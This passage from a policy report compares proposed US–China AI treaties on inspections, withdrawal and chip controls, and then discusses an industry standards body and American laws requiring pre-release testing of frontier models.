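The rule for inspecting a suspected secret site is weaker. The council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote against it. If MIRI's draft copied that voting rule, a council of two could stop an inspection only if both countries voted against it. Each country could then demand inspections of the other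 up to the yearly limit of 20, but that may be an acceptable drawback. No state has ever requested such an inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, so even a stronger right to inspect might go unused.

Scholefield and colleagues propose rules that rely more on judgement. National AI safety institutes would test models and decide whether the risk was acceptable. But an institute may be able to examine only models developed in its own country, so the United States would have to trust a Chinese institute's verdict on a Chinese model, and vice versa. Existing tests also can't certify that a model is safe, so two honest institutes could disagree, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether one of them was biased.

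Under MIRI's draft agreement, a state that leaves would have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other states could still attack its AI facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. This would deter casual exits, but a state that wanted to leave in order to build AI would be unlikely to give up the chips it needed, and would have good reason to cheat secretly or ignore the rule. The threat of force is also much more believable against a small country than against the United States or China.

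Scher and colleagues mention ways to make leaving an agreement physically harder, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips. These would constrain both countries more than a notice period would, but each government would have to give a rival the power to destroy a valuable part of its economy.

The conditional treaty has the opposite problem. Under general treaty law, members usually can't withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The earlier history of exits from the United Nations suggests that states could still leave in practice, and that members would mostly be left arguing over whether a departure was lawful. Scholefield and colleagues also don't say what the other members should do if a state refuses to pause a model that its own institute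 has rejected.

Neither proposal could easily survive a breach by either main member. MIRI's draft is better prepared for cheating by smaller states, while the conditional treaty requires less sacrifice and should be easier to join. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't currently want their full agreement. They sketch a gradual path that starts with joint declarations and chip tracking, then adds secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The new US–China channel for AI incidents would be a small step along that path.

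### A standards body and an American law

A national law could arrive sooner than a treaty. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to CNN's reporting in Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who wants an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. FINRA can fine or expel members, and most firms must belong to it if they want to deal with the public. An AI body would need similar power over its members, because if a developer could leave and keep selling its models, the body would be as easy to abandon as the banks' climate alliance.

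Musk has suggested that rival companies, including three or four Chinese ones, test one another's models. Rivals have the expertise to find faults and a strong motive to look for them. But they also have a motive to exaggerate what they find, and they might learn trade secrets from the tests.

Congress could require testing by law. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would make leading developers accept embedded evaluators. Amodei proposes a broader law that would also cover risk assessments, testing and audits, and the speed of development. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both cited their companies' voluntary pauses when they repeated their calls for tighter rules on 30 November (Grande, 2026). A law would apply the same restraint to their American rivals, so no American developer would lose customers to another by being careful. It would also still apply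 if a company changed its chief executive. But it wouldn't bind developers in China, and a later Congress could repeal it.

Evaluators also need the power to change what a company does. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators need other tools to do this. She wants measurement standards, a way to report failed tests to people outside the company and a duty for the company to fix the faults. Without these, a company could let evaluators in, fail their tests and release the model anyway.

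Some people object that the leading companies would write the rules in their own favor. Three of them are already discussing the standards body, and they could choose tests that their own models pass or that new competitors can't afford. If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year, it would take about 0.03% of revenue at a company with $70 billion and 10% at one with $200 million. A law limited to frontier developers, as Amodei proposes, would avoid much of this burden.

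Established companies can also have selfish reasons to support a good rule. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, backed international limits in 1986, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. The limits still protected the ozone layer. Legislators should therefore judge a proposed AI rule more by what the leading companies would have to give up than by why they support it. They could also require government approval for the standards body's rules and give most of its board seats to people who don't work for a developer.
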